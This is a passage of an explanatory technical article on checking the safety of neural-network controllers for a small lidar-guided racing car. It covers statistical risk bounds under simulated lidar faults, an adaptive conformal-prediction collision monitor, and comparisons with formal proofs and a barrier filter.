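Suppose that a car must stay 30 cm from the walls and that its closest approaches in ten runs are 46, 44, 43, 41, 40, 38, 36, 35, 31 and 22 cm. Subtracting each distance from 30 cm gives costs of −16, −14, −13, −11, −10, −8, −6, −5, −1 and 8 cm, with an average of −7.6 cm. At β = 0.9, the value at risk is the ninth cost, −1 cm, which is within the safety limit. The conditional value at risk is the average of the worst tenth of the runs, here a single run, so it is 8 cm, which exceeds the limit. If that run had come to 2 cm from the wall, the value at risk would still be −1 cm, but the conditional value at risk would rise to 28 cm.

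### From a sample to a bound

These figures describe ten particular runs. To bound the true value at risk, Cleaveland and colleagues take a slightly worse point in the sample, at level β + c instead of β, with

c = √( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N )

Here N is the number of independent runs and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. For ten runs and δ = 0.05, c is 0.66. The bound would then be the cost below which 156% of the runs lie, which is impossible, so the formula gives no bound. About 890 runs are needed to get one. With 50,000 runs, c is 0.016, and the bound is the cost below which 91.6% of the runs lie.

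The formula is stricter than necessary for a single experiment because it remains valid even if the researchers check the result after every new run. A simpler argument works for a fixed sample. The chance that 29 independent runs all do better than the 90% point is at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so the worst of the 29 bounds that point with 95% confidence. Those runs would take less than four minutes of driving on the physical car.

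Bounding the conditional value at risk requires a known limit on how bad a run can be, however many runs there are, because one very rare disaster could dominate the average. A hallway has such a limit, since a car cannot get closer to a wall than touching it. The bound assigns this worst possible score to a share √(ln(1/δ)/2N) of the runs, or about 270 runs out of 50,000. With ten runs the share is 39%, which is more than the whole tail, so the bound equals the worst possible score. The printed formula appears to swap β and 1 − β, but the results appear to come from the correct version, because the conditional value at risk is always the larger of the two measures.

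### Six controllers and three lidar models

Cleaveland and colleagues did not test the 2020 networks. They trained six new ones with the 2020 car model, a reward taken from the 2020 study and the same two algorithms, and simulated the same right turn with 21 rays. For each controller they made 50,000 runs with each of three lidar models:

- exact distances with uniform random noise on every ray;
- the same, with five randomly chosen rays missing for the whole run;
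- scans from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce artificial data by trying to fool a second network that separates real examples from artificial ones.

They trained the GAN on the lidar recordings from the physical runs of 2020. To check it, they fed the six controllers real and artificial scans from the straight part of the hallway and compared the steering commands. For every controller, the GAN's scans produced a distribution of commands much closer to the real one than the other two models' scans did. For one TD3 controller, the distance from the real distribution was 1.3 for the GAN, 7.6 for plain noise and 7.9 for five missing rays. Removing five random rays was no more realistic than plain noise for any of the TD3 controllers. One controller still steered quite differently on the GAN's scans than on real ones, and the check leaves out the turn, where most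 of the difficulty lies.

The table gives the bounds in centimetres at β = 0.9 and 95% confidence. Negative values are on the safe side of the limit.

| Controller | VaR, noise | VaR, five rays missing | VaR, GAN | CVaR, noise | CVaR, five rays missing | CVaR, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: DDPG, 64 neurons | −9.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 | −8.0 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| 2: TD3, 64 neurons | −5.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 | −4.4 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
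| 3: DDPG, 128 neurons | −3.7 | 16.5 | 11.9 | −3.0 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| 4: DDPG, 64 neurons | −9.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −7.9 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| 5: TD3, 128 neurons | −6.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 | −5.6 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| 6: TD3, 64 neurons | −5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | −4.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 |

Every controller looks safe with noise alone, and even the worst tenth of runs keep the required distance on average, but either kind of fault makes every controller unsafe. A positive value at risk here means that at least 8% of the simulated runs came too close to a wall.

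The noise-only results are also a bad guide to which controller to choose. Controllers 1 and 4 have the lowest risk there, but with the GAN all three TD3 controllers have a lower risk than any DDPG controller, by both measures. The model with five missing rays is a better guide, particularly when the controllers are ranked by conditional value at risk. That ranking matches the GAN's except that controllers 2 and 4 change places. Controller 4 has the lowest value at risk of the six under this model because its typical bad runs are mild, but its very worst runs are not, and those better predicted how it would do on realistic scans.

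Nobody drove a physical car with these six networks, so it is unknown whether the ranking holds on one. TD3 also did better in the 2020 runs in the uncovered hallway, but that agreement is between training algorithms, not individual controllers. The two results are also not independent, because the GAN learned from scans recorded in the 2020 runs.

### Carrying a risk bound over to another system

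Cleaveland and colleagues also ask how much the risk can rise when the world differs from the model. Suppose that the car's path in the new system never strays more than Δ from its path in the old one. Moving a car by Δ changes its distance from a wall by at most Δ, so

risk in the new system ≤ risk in the old system + Δ

Two controllers are certain to keep their order after the change only if their risks differ by at least 2Δ. With noise alone, the best and worst values at risk are 5.4 cm apart, so Δ would have to be below 2.7 cm.

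In practice the paths diverge far more than that. Cleaveland and colleagues ran the missing-ray and GAN models from the same 5,000 random starts, and the largest gap between the paths was 2.6 to 2.9 m, depending on the controller. They also tried adding the conditional value at risk of the gap instead of its maximum, which gave risk bounds of 1.6 to 2.5 m. But a car inside a hallway 1.5 m wide can never be more than 0.75 m too close to a wall, so these bounds exclude no possible outcome. The bounds for the ordinary value at risk are lower, at 0.8 to 2.0 m, but still too large. They also lack a proof, because the theorem requires that the risk of a sum never exceed the sum of the risks, and the paper's appendix notes that value at risk does not have this property.

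Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the controller with the lowest risk in the model will probably do best on the real system. This held for their example of an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, where the same two of four controllers had the lowest risk in a simple model and in a detailed physics simulator. It did not hold for the racing car, where controller 1 ranked best of the six by value at risk with noise alone and worst with the GAN.

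### A monitor that predicts collisions

A risk bound, like a proof, is completed before the car sets off, while a runtime monitor works as the car drives and raises an alarm if something is about to go wrong. Many existing monitors detect inputs unlike the training data, but Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. The pole stayed up in many of these settings even though the motion was very unlike anything in training.

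Their monitor therefore predicts the safety score itself. A neural network takes the car's last five states (position, speed and heading) and predicts the next five. The monitor uses these predictions to compute the predicted score, which is the smallest distance from a wall minus 0.3 m. At ten steps a second, the predictions cover half a second, during which the car travels 1.2 m.

The predicted score may be too high, so the monitor keeps a safety margin C and raises an alarm whenever the prediction is below C. If the predicted score is 12 cm, a margin of 15 cm triggers an alarm, while a margin of 8 cm does not. Five steps after each prediction, the monitor can compute the true score and record how much the prediction exceeded it. It sets C to the 1 − δₜ quantile of these errors, the value that a fraction 1 − δₜ of them do not exceed.

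With a fixed δₜ, this would be ordinary conformal prediction, which fails if new errors are larger than the old ones. The monitor adjusts δₜ by a method from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target miss rate, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each miss therefore lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises δₜ by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine successes.

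Larger margins also cause more false alarms. To limit these, Lin and colleagues save the stretches of driving where the prediction was poor, group similar ones and train an extra predictor for each group. The monitor then picks the predictor that best fits the car's recent motion. In one example, a retrained predictor improved at the corners but got worse on the straights, so the monitor had to switch between the old and new predictors.

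### What the monitor guarantees

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change. If the monitor raises no alarm during T steps, the probability that the car keeps its distance over the next half second, averaged over those steps, is at least

1 − δ − (δ + γ)/(Tγ)

With the values Lin and colleagues chose, this is 0.9 − 21/T, where T is the number of steps. For the seventy steps of a 2020 run, that is 60%. Reaching 89% takes 2,100 steps, or three and a half minutes of driving.

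The average also doesn't show where in the lap the errors occur. A lap of the square hallway takes about 300 steps, about 44 of them in the four turns. A monitor that was wrong in 30 of those 44 steps and right everywhere else would still meet a 90% rate. This concern is realistic because Lin and colleagues observed sudden drops in the simulated results when the car reached places that are hard to drive through safely, such as sharp corners.

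Gibbs and Candès also had a bound for short periods, but *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) lists three assumptions behind it and acknowledges that none can reasonably be expected to hold in practice. One is that the predictor is not retrained along the way, but Lin and colleagues do retrain theirs. Holding to a long-run rate can also reduce accuracy, a trade-off that *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) analyses. For example, after a burst of misses at a corner, the monitor widens its margin for the following straight, where the extra margin may be unnecessary.

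### Results with missing rays and noise

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation on one of the 2020 controllers, a DDPG network with 64 neurons per layer. They trained and calibrated the predictor on runs with a correct lidar, then simulated 200 runs in each of four conditions: three rays missing, five rays missing, uniform noise of up to 0.9 on every ray, and uniform noise of up to 1.0 on every ray. The noise can only lengthen a reading, and at the higher level it makes the 1.5 m hallway look about 2.5 m wide on average.

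They compared the adaptive margin with no margin, the fixed margin of ordinary conformal prediction, and robust conformal prediction, a variant that allows for a limited change in the data. The table shows the results for the two harsher conditions. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and warning time is measured in steps, with a maximum of five.

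| Monitor | Recall, five rays missing | Recall, noise 1.0 | Warning, five rays missing | Warning, noise 1.0 | Precision, five rays missing | Precision, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 48% | 79% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed margin | 56% | 90% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 85% | 79% |
| Robust margin | 45% | 63% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 87% | 87% |
| Adaptive margin | 56% | 96% | 3.1 | 4.8 | 92% | 61% |
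| Adaptive margin, retrained | 94% | 98% | 4.8 | 4.9 | 76% | 79% |

With noise, the adaptive margin accounts for most of the improvement, and retraining then removes many of the false alarms. With five missing rays, the adaptive margin alone predicts no more violations than a fixed one, and nearly all the improvement comes from retraining. A retrained monitor has already collected data in the new condition, so the 56% would be the better estimate for the first time a car met a shiny wall.

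Lin and colleagues report similar trends with three missing rays and with noise up to 0.9. For all four conditions, they give the predictor's average error and the coverage of the two non-adaptive margins, meaning how often each margin was large enough. The target coverage was 90%.

| Condition | Prediction error, original | Prediction error, retrained | Coverage, fixed margin | Coverage, robust margin |
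|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct lidar | 0.052 | – | 92% | 41% |
| Three rays missing | 0.090 | 0.081 | 89% | 39% |
| Five rays missing | 0.103 | 0.081 | 88% | 37% |
| Noise up to 0.9 | 0.082 | 0.045 | 74% | 36% |
| Noise up to 1.0 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 72% | 37% |

The adaptive margin's coverage stayed within its theoretical limits throughout. The fixed margin's coverage almost reached the target with missing lidar rays but fell well short with noise. Retraining improved the predictor less with missing rays because fewer of its errors in that case were large enough for the monitor to save.

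With a correct lidar, the robust margin covered 41% of cases and the fixed margin covered 92%. This is odd, because a robust margin should be at least as wide as a fixed one from the same calibration data. Lin and colleagues attribute the robust margin's low coverage to a change in the data that exceeded what the method allows, but something other than that change must have lowered it, so the comparison does not show that the method itself is poor.

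The largest simplification is that the monitor receives the car's exact position and a perfect map, so the missing lidar rays affect only the controller. On the physical car, a monitor would probably have to estimate the position from the same faulty lidar. It would then check its predictions against estimated distances, and a wrong estimate could hide a near miss.

Unlike an alarm, the filter described in *ATOM-CBF* (2025) can steer the car. It overrides the controller near an obstacle and keeps a larger margin when its perception network's output for a scan is uncertain. In simulation, an F1Tenth car had to pass obstacles of unfamiliar shapes. It collided in 18% of 1,000 runs with an ordinary filter. With the new filter it never collided, but it got stuck in 4% or 66% of runs, depending on how the filter measured uncertainty.

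### Compared with a Verisig proof

A Verisig proof covers every starting position in the 20 cm strip. A risk bound, like the conformal one, covers a run drawn at random, and which failures it can miss depends on the risk measure. If a controller crashed from every start in one centimetre of the strip, the proof would fail. With starts spread evenly, only 5% of runs would crash, and the value at risk at β = 0.9 could still be well below zero. The conditional value at risk would include those crashes, but runs with wide safety margins in the rest of the tail could keep the average negative. But a risk bound requires no equations for the network or the sensor, only independent runs, which could come from the physical car.

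Neither guarantee holds once the lidar's behavior changes. In principle, theory about the gap between two systems could extend the risk bound to cover the change, but the gaps measured for this car were far too large.

The monitor's guarantee still holds after any such change because it covers the monitor's predictions, not the controller's driving. It would hold even for a car that crashed on every lap, if the alarms came often enough. During an alarm, the car is not guaranteed to be safe, and the driver or a backup system has at most half a second to act.
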